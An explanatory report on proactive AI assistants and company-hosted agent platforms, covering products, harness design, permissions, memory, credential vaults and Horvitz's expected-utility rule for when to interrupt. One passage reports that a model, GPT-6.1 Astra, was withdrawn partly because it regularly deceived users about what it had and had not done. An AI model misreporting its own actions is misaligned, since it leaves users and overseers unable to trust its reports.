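# Proactive AI Assistants and Company-Hosted Agents: How They Work, and How Consent, Interruption and Accountability Are Handled

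## What proactive assistants are and how they reached the market

A proactive AI assistant is a program, built around a large language model, that works for one person and can start a task or conversation without a new request. The chatbots that made these models famous mostly just reply when the user types something, whereas a proactive assistant keeps running after the user closes the app. For example, it checks new email against the calendar and messages the user when something looks worth their attention. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each released one in some form between September and December 2026, and Google and Microsoft have their own.

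A traveller is booked on an 8 a.m. flight from Chicago to Boston on Thursday and has a client meeting there at 2 p.m. On Tuesday night the airline emails to say that the flight will now leave at noon, so it will land after 3 p.m. Boston time. A chatbot can help only after the traveller has seen the email, noticed the clash, opened the app and described the problem, by which point the traveller has done most of the work.

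### Terms and parties

An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling software tools as well as writing replies. If the traveller told it to "sort out Thursday", an agent would search their email for the new departure time, find the clash in their calendar, look up earlier flights and present options. At each step the model outputs a request, and the ordinary software around it (the harness) carries it out and returns the result. The agent becomes a proactive assistant when a timer or the arrival of the airline's email can start this process without the traveller.

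Proactive assistants need connectors, which let an agent read or change data in another service. OpenAI calls them plugins and Google calls them Connected Apps. Reading and changing data are separate permissions. For example, people who connect their email to Muse, Meta's assistant, choose whether it can only read their mail or also send mail on their behalf, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

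An agent also needs a computer to run on. If that computer is the traveller's laptop, the work stops when the lid closes. A company-hosted agent can keep working because its control program, workspace and stored state are on the AI company's servers. Muse is hosted this way, as are the agents that other businesses build on an AI company's platform. For example, a travel agency could offer its customers a rebooking agent without hosting it. Anthropic sells such a platform, Claude Managed Agents, and reused the platform's design for handling passwords in its own consumer assistant, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes.

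One rescheduled flight can therefore involve up to four parties. The AI company builds the model and runs the service. The business customer, here the travel agency, builds its own product on the AI company's platform. If the traveller uses Muse directly, there is no business customer. The user is the traveller. The third party is anyone the agent affects who neither uses it nor provides it, such as the client in Boston whose afternoon schedule changes. The client hasn't agreed to any of this and may not know that software wrote the email asking for a later start.

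### Four degrees of initiative

"Proactive" describes a wide range of behaviour, the mildest of which is a briefing. On Wednesday morning the traveller gets a short summary of the day ahead, including a line with the new departure time. The assistant leaves everything else to the traveller, and a mistaken line wastes a few seconds of reading.

At the next level of proactivity, the assistant suggests a step. It might tell the traveller that there are seats on the 8:40 and ask whether they want to switch. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* gives a very similar example for its assistant, Gemini Spark, in which a user asks to be told about any flight delay and to get a proposed change to the itinerary.

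The next stage is a draft, where the assistant fills in the rebooking form and writes the note to the client but sends neither until the user taps to approve. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives a similar example, using "dot" for each user's assistant. A television that the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The dot finds the lower price, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

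At the far end, the assistant acts under a standing permission, which is consent given once that covers a class of future actions. Suppose that in August the traveller wrote, "Whenever an airline moves my flight, take the nearest earlier one if it costs under $100 more, and tell whoever I am meeting." On Tuesday night the assistant does this while the traveller sleeps. If the model misread the email, or the client had already moved the meeting, the error reaches other people before the traveller knows about it. Google warns Spark users that when a scheduled task runs while they are offline, they may be unable to stop an unintended action.

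These degrees apply to individual actions, so one assistant can brief its user about a flight, draft a reply to a lawyer and archive newsletters under a standing permission, all within an hour. Starting work unasked is also different from acting without approval. Meta, Google and Anthropic all promise some check with the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email, while OpenAI invites users to define what their dot may do on its own. The initiative that today's products offer is mostly the freedom to start work. Permission to finish it without checking with the user again is rarer and causes most of the problems.

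### From Pulse to dots

OpenAI's first attempt, ChatGPT Pulse, only delivered briefings. It appeared on 25 September 2025 as a phone-only preview for subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Pulse feature lets ChatGPT start the conversation*, ChatGPT went through the user's past chats, saved feedback and any linked apps each night, then delivered a set of cards to skim the next day. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) argued that a chat window is limited by what people know to ask for and always leaves the next step to them.

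Doubts about Pulse appeared the same week. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* questioned how often anyone wants a language model to contact them unprompted, and VentureBeat reported a concern that Pulse would distract the people it was supposed to help. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) warned that a more helpful assistant might encourage users to share more private data. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who presented the feature, wrote in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that every new data stream a user connects would create more actions for the assistant to take.

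The pattern for assistants that act came from outside the big companies. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent, under another name in November 2025. It spread very quickly in early 2026. Users install it on their own machines, choose which company's model powers it, and talk to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. A timer called the heartbeat prompts the agent to run through a checklist, every half hour by default, and the agent messages the user only if something on the list needs attention. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 to work on personal agents.

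Muse and dots have much the same parts as OpenClaw: a computer for the agent, lasting memory, a chat thread, and work that continues between messages. Some of OpenClaw's design probably carried over, since Steinberger is at OpenAI, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove it. The main change is that the company provides the computer. OpenClaw users had to set up and secure their own machines, whereas Meta says anyone can use Muse, "no technical experience required."

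Google's Gemini Spark came out before Meta's Muse. The change log in Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) goes back to 19 May 2026, and a wider rollout began on 17 June, at first without Japan, India, Canada and several other large markets. Muse followed on 8 September. It works in a chat thread, and users can name it and give it an avatar, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta billed it as the world's first personal agent "built for everyone". Spark was available earlier, but it needs a paid subscription, while Muse has a free tier. Muse is open only to adults, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Microsoft announced a feature called Autopilot inside its Copilot app on 25 September, according to Herrera's *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users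 with AI agents* (2026).

OpenAI launched dots at its developer conference on 29 September. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe them as "always-on agents" that make progress between conversations, each with its own cloud computer. A day earlier, the company had announced that it was scrapping a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because that model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. This would be an especially serious fault in an assistant that works out of sight, and OpenAI's executives said that dots would run on the older, better-behaved GPT-6 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

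Anthropic opened a waitlist for Claude Duet on 21 October. A week later, some American users of dots could text their dot like any other contact, and the dot began texting them unprompted.

On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots from the $100-a-month Pro plan to the $20 Plus plan and released them in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area for the first time. Cost had kept them off the cheaper plan, because an assistant that keeps checking an inbox uses computing power even when nothing turns up, whereas a chatbot uses it only when somebody asks it something. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that OpenAI now routes some of the work to cheaper models, one of which costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks, by OpenAI's measure. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, attributed the European delay to regulatory approval.

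The same release also lets a dot sign in to websites with stored passwords if the user approves, and in the United States it can pay for things through a ChatGPT wallet. OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses and to have them join meetings, take notes and answer questions privately. Joining meetings would bring dots into contact with groups of people other than the user.

### What is available in December 2026

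Access to these products changes from month to month, so each row of the table below includes the date of its evidence.

OpenAI states that dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, but Ortiz says those workspaces have a free trial until 13 January and that the default switches on only then. The plugin count comes from a Ukrainian news item, Сизов's *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus* (2026), and the age limit from a Chinese one, 凤凰网's *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户* (2026).

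Google's help page mentions only the top Ultra subscription for Spark, but Moon (2026), in *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant*, reported in July that American subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan were getting it too. Spark was still limited by plan and region in mid-October, according to Begeek's *Gemini Spark* (2026).

Microsoft's Autopilot is the least settled of the five. It began reaching customers in the company's Frontier early-access program on 17 November, according to Spataro's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026). Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features announced at that event and found that 76 were generally available, not including Autopilot. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

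| Assistant | Where it runs | What it connects to | When it checks for work | Who can get it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | A dedicated virtual machine (a walled-off computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud | Apps the user chooses, including email; its own web browser | Continues after the app closes; comes back when something changes or it needs approval | Adults in the US; free, with paid plans for heavier use | Meta and ABC News, September |
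| Dots (OpenAI) | Its own cloud computer | More than 10,000 plugins, among them Gmail, Slack and Google Drive | Works between conversations; can watch pages and accounts for changes | Plus, Pro and Business plans in supported regions, and Enterprise; Plus and Pro users must be 18 | OpenAI, Сизов and 凤凰网, December |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | Used through a phone app or claude.ai; continues while the user is away | Apps the user connects, including email | A brief each morning, then a watch on connected apps through the day | Pro and Max subscribers in the US, by waitlist | Anthropic, October |
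| Gemini Spark (Google) | A remote browser and computer, or the user's own Chrome browser | Gmail, Calendar, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Drive, Keep, Tasks and custom apps | At times, or after events, that the user sets | Ultra subscribers, and AI Pro in the US; not the EEA, Nigeria, Switzerland or the UK | Google and Moon, July and August |
| Autopilot (Microsoft) | Inside the Copilot app | Copilot as a whole draws on Microsoft 365 mail, Teams and files | — | Frontier early-access customers; may need an extra license | Spataro and Office Watch, November |

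The fourth column shows how loosely companies use the word "proactive". A Spark schedule runs because the user wrote a rule for it, while Duet monitors the connected apps and is supposed to decide on its own what warrants a message. Both would catch the Boston flight, but Spark would do so only if the user had already written a rule that covered flights.

### What they are for, and what testers found

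The companies mostly market these assistants as relief from errands. Meta's examples include getting more money for a used car, lowering a bill, and turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. In OpenAI's examples, dots catch an unexplained rise in an internet bill, watch for apartments within a budget, and rearrange the shifts at a volunteer event. Anthropic aims Duet at professionals and small business owners with more to do than they can track, and promises that it will message them only when something needs them. Google's examples are more modest, such as clearing out newsletters and compiling a news digest. However, Google's *Gemini Spark updates* also proposes a budget spreadsheet that Spark builds from invoices on the user's Mac and refreshes on a schedule.

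Google is also the most candid about the limits. It calls Spark experimental, tells users to avoid tasks they consider sensitive, and says their active supervision is their most important protection. This need for supervision conflicts with their reason for buying an assistant, which was to stop paying attention.

How the companies make money may affect what their assistants suggest. OpenAI charges a subscription for dots. Newsroom America reports that Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, so Meta would earn more when users buy more. Nothing public so far indicates that this has biased Muse's suggestions, though the product is only three months old.

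Most of the published hands-on reports are about dots, and they are favorable. Casey Newton of Platformer, whose testing the Newsroom America summary calls limited, was more impressed by dots than by the other agents he had tried. His dot turned down a radio request that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy, and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped complete an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. Ortiz, a self-described skeptic who had rarely found a truly helpful use for an agent, set up a dot more or less by accident and gave it no instructions. It began sending her observations that "honestly amazed" her. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* reports that a dot picked up something its tester had completely missed.

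These accounts come from a few technology journalists in the first weeks of a new product, so they are thin evidence about anyone else's experience. The one large test, ShellBench, was less favorable. This benchmark of everyday agent tasks drew on more than ten million anonymized real interactions and tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The most advanced of them failed more than a third of the time, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by 凤凰网. ShellBench tested models, so the finished products may do better or worse.

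The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Much of the testers' delight came from the assistant noticing a clash, an oversight or something else nobody had asked about. A wrong notice is a small nuisance that the user forgets, while a good one is delightful. An assistant that fails one time in three could therefore still be pleasant to use if it only gives briefings and suggestions, but the same failure rate would be intolerable in one that rebooks flights overnight.

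## How a company-hosted agent runs

An assistant that rebooks flights overnight works in a loop. The harness sends the model its instructions and a history of the task. The model answers with a message or a request to use a tool, such as a calendar search. If it requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model answers without requesting a tool, or when the harness has to wait for someone. The model only produces text, so it can't read a calendar or change a booking unless the harness acts on that text.

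When an agent is company-hosted, the AI company runs this loop. Suppose the travel agency builds its rebooking agent on Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, which is still in beta.

### What the travel agency sets up

The agency's programmers first define an agent, which on this platform means a saved configuration of the model, the written instructions (the system prompt), the tools, and any "skills" (files of reusable know-how). They also define an environment, which determines where the agent's code will run. They define each of these once. Then, whenever an airline reschedules a traveller's flight, the agency's software starts a session, which is a running copy of the agent with its own task and history. The software and the session exchange events, which are messages, tool results and status updates. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* lists agents, environments, sessions and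 events as the platform's four basic concepts.

The built-in tools let the agent run commands, edit files and search the web. Connectors to outside services use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software. The agency can also write custom tools, which run inside its own software.

### One run from start to finish

The airline's notice reaches the agency at 11 p.m. on Tuesday. The agency's software starts a session and sends it an event containing the new departure time and a request to find a flight that still arrives in time for the meeting. The harness sends the event, the system prompt and the tool descriptions to the model, which replies with a request to read Thursday's calendar.

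Before carrying out the request, the harness checks the permission policy the agency chose for that tool. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, a policy can let a tool run automatically, make it wait for approval, or leave each decision to Anthropic's server. By default, built-in tools run automatically and connector calls wait for approval. The agency has set the calendar connector to run automatically, because reading a calendar does little harm and the traveller is asleep. These policies don't cover custom tools, so the agency has to write its own checks for them.

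The harness fetches the calendar, records the result in the session's log and calls the model again. The model's input now includes the 2 p.m. meeting. The model requests a flight search, receives a list that includes the 8:40 flight, and requests a booking through the airline connector. That connector requires approval, so the session pauses and the agency's software texts the traveller.

A paused session is called "idle", and Anthropic's *Session event stream* gives three possible reasons: the agent finished its turn or someone interrupted it, a tool call needs an answer, or the session reached its spending limit. The platform saves the state of the agent's workspace and can wait indefinitely for the approval, but the airline won't hold the seat, so the 8:40 flight may be full by the time the traveller wakes up.

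If the traveller says yes in time, the harness tries to make the booking and returns the result to the model, which writes a closing message. The run can finish even if the booking failed. OpenAI warns developers who use its similar platform that a completed turn doesn't guarantee that every tool worked. The agency should check with the airline that the booking exists before telling the traveller that the trip is booked.

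A long session can outgrow the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The harness can then replace older events with a summary, which developers call compaction, or drop old tool results. Either could remove a remark that matters later, such as the traveller's need to be home by six. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* acknowledges that it is hard to know in advance which details a later step will need. Anthropic's platform therefore keeps the complete log outside the context window, where the agent can reread any part of it. To recover a lost detail, the agent still has to look for it in the log.

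### Schedules and memory

The agency can also start sessions on a schedule. Anthropic added scheduled runs on 9 June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026). The agency might have the agent check all its customers' flights at six every morning.

Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* describes several rules that the agency might not expect. A schedule keeps using the version of the agent it started with, so if the agency corrects a mistake in the instructions, the morning check will keep repeating it until someone also updates the schedule. Pausing a schedule prevents future runs but doesn't stop a session that has already started, and the platform doesn't make up runs missed during the pause. Spending limits apply to each run, so a $20 limit on a daily check allows about $600 a month.

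Each scheduled run is a new session with a new history. For the agent to remember that a traveller hates early flights, the agency has to attach a memory store, a set of files that the agent can read and add to. The agency can also read and edit these files, and every change creates a saved version, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. Stores can have different permissions. For example, the agency could keep its refund rules in a shared store that agents can only read, and each traveller's preferences in a personal store that the agent can update.

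Memory also makes mistakes last longer. If the agent misreads a joke about never flying before noon and saves it as a preference, the error will affect that traveller's bookings for months. Once someone notices the pattern, the agency can use the change log described in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* to find the session that the memory came from, and can go back to an earlier version.

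### Passwords and crashes

The agent needs to access the traveller's accounts, preferably without ever holding the passwords. The agency stores each traveller's credentials in a separate "vault" and names that vault when it starts a session. When the agent uses a connector, a proxy outside the workspace takes the login from the vault and adds it to the request. For services that use a secret key, the workspace holds a meaningless placeholder, and the platform swaps in the real key only as the request leaves. The agency can also list the web addresses that may receive the key, which Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* strongly recommends.

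The agent can use a key it can't read, which limits what an attacker could trick it into revealing. The protection covers only outgoing requests, so if a service responds to the key with a temporary token, that token arrives in the workspace readable. When a traveller withdraws access, the agency deletes the credential. The platform rechecks credentials periodically, so the change reaches running sessions without a restart.

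Anthropic's first design kept the harness, the log and the workspace in one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the whole session was lost. To find out why it had failed, engineers had to open a command line inside it. Because the container often held user data, they couldn't in practice debug it this way.

Anthropic then separated the three parts. If the workspace (which Anthropic calls the sandbox) crashes, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can try again in a new sandbox. If the harness crashes, a replacement reads the log and continues from the last recorded event. Sessions also start faster because they no longer wait for a sandbox they may not need. The median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by over 90%.

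The log isn't always enough to recover from a crash. If the airline accepts a booking and the harness fails before recording the reply, the replacement harness will find a request with no reply, and if it tries again it might buy a second seat. The agency therefore needs a booking tool that recognises duplicate requests, as payment software must.

### Keeping the work on the customer's machines

Some businesses don't want an agent to open their files on someone else's computer. Since May 2026 they have been able to supply the sandbox themselves. The business runs a small program, called a worker, that collects sessions from a queue at Anthropic, carries out each tool call locally and sends back the result.

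Even when tools run locally, their inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*. The model needs them to decide on the next step. If the agent opens a scanned passport to check its expiry date, the file stays with the agency, but the text that the tool extracts goes to Anthropic. Anthropic also still runs the loop and stores the session's log.

On 12 November Anthropic announced a version in which the customer runs everything except the model. *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the harness, sandboxes, credentials and session history among the parts that move to the customer. Requests to Claude can go to Anthropic, to Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, or through the customer's own gateway. So far the version is in private beta, and businesses can join only through Anthropic's account team,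 according to *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (Cornelißen, 2026).

### How other platforms divide control

OpenAI's equivalent, the Agents API, is very similar. Released in public beta on 10 September, it also runs the loop for the customer and lets the customer choose the sandbox. One difference is that its harness, Codex, is open source. In *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), OpenAI invites developers to inspect the code, although OpenAI operates the copy that their agents use. The API is also more restrictive about location, since it supports data residency only in the United States (OpenAI, *Agents API*). Developers who want to keep the loop, the storage and the approvals in their own application can use a separate product, the Agents SDK, according to OpenAI's comparison of the two.

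Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems, divides control over tools within the customer's organisation. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, administrators can allow a tool, forbid it or require approval for its use, and these rules cover every custom agent. Someone who writes a custom agent can only add rules that allow tools. On Anthropic's platform, the permission policy is part of the agent's configuration, so whoever writes the configuration also sets the policy.

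Amazon and Google offer Claude Managed Agents through their clouds. There, a worker on the customer's machines signs in with an Amazon or Google identity instead of an Anthropic key, so the customer's cloud administrators can decide which workers may connect. Google's version also requires customers to write their own worker.

### Who can change what

The table shows how control divides on the standard, fully hosted version of Claude Managed Agents.

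| | AI company (Anthropic) | Business customer (travel agency) | User (traveller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Decides which models to offer and when to retire them | Picks one from the list | Chooses only if the agency offers a choice |
| Instructions | Trains the model; controls how the harness condenses the history | Writes the system prompt; on newer models, can add to it during a session | Sends requests through the agency's app |
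| Tools | Supplies and updates the built-in tools | Switches tools on or off; adds connectors and custom tools | Connects accounts, or declines to |
| Permissions | Can refuse a risky call if the agency has left the decision to its server | Sets the policy for each tool | Approves only what the agency's app passes on |
| Logs | Stores them; can withhold some content | Reads and deletes them | Sees what the agency shows |
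| Stop command | Runs the servers, so can halt any session | Can interrupt a session, pause a schedule or set a spending limit | Needs a stop button that the agency has built |

The agency can read the session's events, but the log omits the model's thoughts and records only that it was thinking. Anthropic's *Reference* also describes a placeholder for content that Anthropic withholds under its own policies.

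The user has the least control, and most of that control depends on the agency's programming. Slack, the workplace chat service, gives users a button to stop an agent. Clicking it notifies the business customer's app, which must then stop the work itself, according to Slack's *agent session stopped*. Runloop, which rents out machines for agents to work on, warns that deleting an OpenAI session doesn't shut down the machine. Stopping an agent may therefore depend on four companies' software.

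With Muse or dots, there is no agency between the user and the company, so Meta or OpenAI holds the powers in both of the first two columns. The user can more easily tell whom to complain to, but no separate business chooses stricter settings on the user's behalf.

### What hosting changes

An AI company can fix all the agents it hosts at once. Anthropic's engineers found that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so they added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, which made the resets useless. On a hosted platform, Anthropic can make such a change once for all its customers, whereas a business with its own harness has to find and fix the problem itself. The same applies to security flaws. The company also holds the session logs, so it can spot an attack that hits many customers at once,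 while each customer would see only one odd session.

The same arrangement means that a bad update to the harness can reach every agent on the platform, including agents whose owners changed nothing. Central logging also makes the service unsuitable for some customers. Anthropic doesn't offer zero data retention (not keeping the customer's data) for the hosted service. It also doesn't offer the agreement that US health privacy law (HIPAA) requires, so an American clinic couldn't use the platform for patient records.

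Customers also depend on the host to stay up. If Anthropic's loop fails, the agents stop, even those whose sandboxes are on the customer's own machines. A rate limit can also block a scheduled run. The platform then records the failure and waits for the next scheduled time, so a weekly check would be delayed by a week.

The best-documented risk is that the host withdraws the product. On 6 October 2025, OpenAI launched Agent Builder, a tool for designing agents that OpenAI would then host. Less than eight months later, an update to OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced that Agent Builder would shut down on 30 November 2026. OpenAI pointed customers to the Agents SDK, which they have to run themselves, or to agents inside ChatGPT. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who had used Agent Builder for several clients objected that managing the backend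 himself would make the work uneconomic. OpenAI released the Agents API, which hosts the agent loop, three months after the notice.

OpenAI had already shut down its earlier Assistants API on 26 August 2026, after giving a year's notice in *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025). Microsoft retired its own version on the same day, according to Collab365's *Azure OpenAI retires Assistants API next week* (2026), so customers who had bought it through Microsoft lost it too. Collab365 points out that customers moving to a replacement have to test permissions and failure handling again, as well as copy their old instructions across.

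Providers also retire models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and three months for specialised versions, but a preview model may get only two weeks. It also reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. This exception is sensible, because a dangerous model shouldn't keep running for six months, but customers can't plan for when it will be used.

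### Hosting or running one's own

The main argument for hosting is that it saves labour. The company Every used to run dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented machines, and its engineers spent much of their time watching them, repairing crashes and renewing expired logins. It moved to Claude Managed Agents so that its small team could work on the agent itself, according to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* lists a hosting fee of $0.08 per hour of active running, plus the usual charge for the model. An agent that works for ten minutes a day would cost about 40 cents a month to host.

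The evidence that hosted agents also perform better is weaker. Anthropic reports that success at generating structured files rose by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop, but the test was internal and that was the best case. A business with its own well-tuned harness might gain much less.

Running its own agent makes most sense for a business that has sensitive data or an agent it can't do without. The business keeps the logs, decides when the harness changes, and can go on using a harness that the AI company has abandoned. It still depends on a provider for the model unless it runs one with downloadable weights.

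A company that hosts its own agent also takes over the repairs. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report by The New Stack that customers using Anthropic's self-hosted version have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. A bank with engineers on duty all night could probably meet that deadline, but a travel agency that closes at six would find it difficult. The agency is likely better off letting Anthropic host the agent and keeping its own copy of the instructions and tools in case it has to move the agent elsewhere.

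## How an assistant decides to speak or act unasked

The harness can run a model at any hour, but most of what the model finds isn't worth messaging the user about. For example, an airline's email about a traveller's noon departure might arrive on Tuesday night along with forty others. The assistant has to notice it, work out why it matters, and decide whether to wake the traveller, book another seat or wait until morning.

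### From signal to choice

The process starts with a signal, such as a new email, a drop in a price the assistant is watching, or a timer. The model infers a need from the signal. For example, if an email reports that a noon flight is delayed and will land after the traveller's 2 p.m. meeting has begun, the model infers that the traveller probably wants an earlier flight. It then comes up with a possible action, here a switch to the 8:40, and chooses whether to stay silent, ask or act. A mistake at one step affects the steps after it. If the model never opens the calendar, it treats the delay as harmless and doesn't consider rebooking.

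Companies are fairly open about the signals their assistants use. DoNews' *Claude推出主动型Agent Duet，满脑子还是上班* reports that Muse checks email and documents about every 30 minutes, while Duet does so only every few hours. Anthropic says this is because constant checking would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster. In the Boston flight example, the 8:40 could sell out during the longer wait. Between conversations, OpenAI's dots read the connected apps with read-only tools, which OpenAI calls "proactive research", according to Reynar (2026) in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that dots can also run scheduled checks.

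The companies also publish limits on what their assistants may do unasked. Duet, for example, can read, draft and prepare on its own but has to stop before it sends, pays or deletes anything.

The public descriptions of Duet, dots and Muse don't explain how the model decides what needs the user's attention and what can wait, whether it ever puts a number on its confidence, or how many of its messages users didn't want. Anthropic presents this judgement as Duet's most valuable feature. It also admits that Duet can misjudge what is urgent, according to *What Claude Duet means for your workday* (Owen, 2026). The model probably reads its instructions and the new email, then decides whether to write a message without any explicit calculation.

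### Horvitz's rule

A much older program did make the calculation explicit. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz described LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the first step.) Whenever the user opened an email, a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment.

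The rule behind that choice is to take whichever option has the highest expected utility. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, given the evidence so far. Each option has one score for the case where the user wants the action and another for the case where they don't. Its expected score is:

p × (score if wanted) + (1 − p) × (score if unwanted)

Suppose silence scores 0 whether or not the traveller wants the flight rebooked. Rebooking scores +10 if they want it and −40 if they don't, perhaps because the client has already moved the meeting and the assistant has paid for a seat nobody needs. Asking scores +8 if they want the change, slightly less than rebooking because they have to read and answer a message. It scores −1 if they don't, because the message briefly annoys them.

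Asking is better than staying silent when 8p − (1 − p) > 0, which means p is above 1/9, or about 0.11. Acting is better than asking when 10p − 40(1 − p) > 8p − (1 − p), which means p is above 39/41, or about 0.95. The assistant should therefore stay silent when p is below 0.11, ask when p is between 0.11 and 0.95, and rebook without asking when p is above 0.95.

Now suppose the traveller is in the middle of a presentation, so a question scores only +5 if they want the change and −4 if they don't. The same calculation gives thresholds of 4/9 and 36/41, so the range for asking shrinks to between about 0.44 and 0.88.

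| p | Silence | Act | Ask (cheap interruption) | Ask (costly interruption) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −37.5 | −0.6 | −3.6 | Silence in both cases |
| 0.30 | 0 | −25 | 1.7 | −1.3 | Ask if cheap, silence if costly |
| 0.60 | 0 | −10 | 4.4 | 1.4 | Ask in both cases |
| 0.90 | 0 | 5 | 7.1 | 4.1 | Ask if cheap, act if costly |
| 0.97 | 0 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.7 | Act in both cases |

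The more disruptive an interruption is, the more often the assistant should stay silent and, less comfortably, the more often it should act without asking. At p = 0.9, it should ask a traveller who is idly scrolling, but rebook without asking for one who is on stage. If a question is unpleasant enough, asking is never the best option. For example, if a phone call at 3 a.m. scores +2 or −10, the assistant should stay silent up to p = 0.8 and act above it.

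Staying silent can also harm the user, and Horvitz points out that the harm is greater when the user is in a hurry. If the last seats on the 8:40 are selling and silence would score −10 for a traveller who wanted one, asking becomes worthwhile once p, the probability that the traveller wants a seat, passes about 0.05.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) updates the rule for language-model agents. Its agent first rules out inadmissible actions, then picks one of four modes: silent, ask, assist or act. The paper also gives silence an "option value", because an agent that waits can still step in later. If the seats aren't selling, the assistant loses little by waiting to ask until the traveller wakes up.

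LookOut could also do less when a case was doubtful. Horvitz reasoned that a modest step done correctly is better than an ambitious guess that the user has to undo. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. An assistant that fills in the rebooking form without submitting it follows the same principle.

### Where the numbers go wrong

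The rule depends on accurate inputs, and overestimating p can greatly lower the score. Suppose the model estimates p at 0.96 in a batch of cases where travellers want the rebooking only 80% of the time. Under the rule, the assistant acts and scores an average of zero, whereas asking would have averaged 6.2.

LookOut could check its guesses by watching whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message. It saved the message as relevant or irrelevant and retrained itself on the results. An assistant that handles flights, invoices and lawyers' letters has fewer examples of each, and its feedback is lopsided. The user will complain about a pointless message at 11 p.m. but won't know to complain about a useful one that was never sent. An assistant that learns only from complaints could therefore end up sending too few messages.

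The scores are even harder to estimate. The traveller never supplied the −40 for an unwanted booking, so the assistant has to guess how much a mistake would hurt. If the score should be −400, because the fare is non-refundable and the old seat has gone, the threshold for acting rises from about 0.95 to 0.995. Very few inferences from an inbox justify that much confidence. The scores also change during the day, since a tenth message is more irritating than the first. People who get too many questions may start tapping "yes" without reading, which makes asking less useful as a safeguard.

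Horvitz let users set the scores themselves or, more simply, choose the two thresholds. Users are the right people to decide this, though few could readily say whether they want an assistant to act at 0.9 or 0.95.

### What an interruption costs

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), a study of AI help for programmers, treats an interruption as an event that "breaks the coherence of an ongoing task". The damage depends on how much the person is keeping in mind and which part of the task they are doing. A question asked between two tasks may barely disrupt them, while the same question in the middle of a calculation can force them to start again.

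Horvitz's team recorded how long several users spent on an email before opening the calendar. The users took longer over longer messages, up to a point where the delay levelled off. LookOut therefore waited before offering help, with a longer wait for longer messages. It could also learn an individual user's timing.

More recent evidence suggests that timing strongly affects whether users accept suggestions. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an earlier two-week study in which 18 users accepted identical suggestions three times as often when they considered the moment appropriate. An appropriate moment might be just after the user had expressed frustration, rather than in the middle of a task. Timing accounted for 40% of the variation in acceptance. The sample is small, and the users themselves judged which moments were appropriate, so someone who disliked a suggestion may have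 blamed its timing, although that alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

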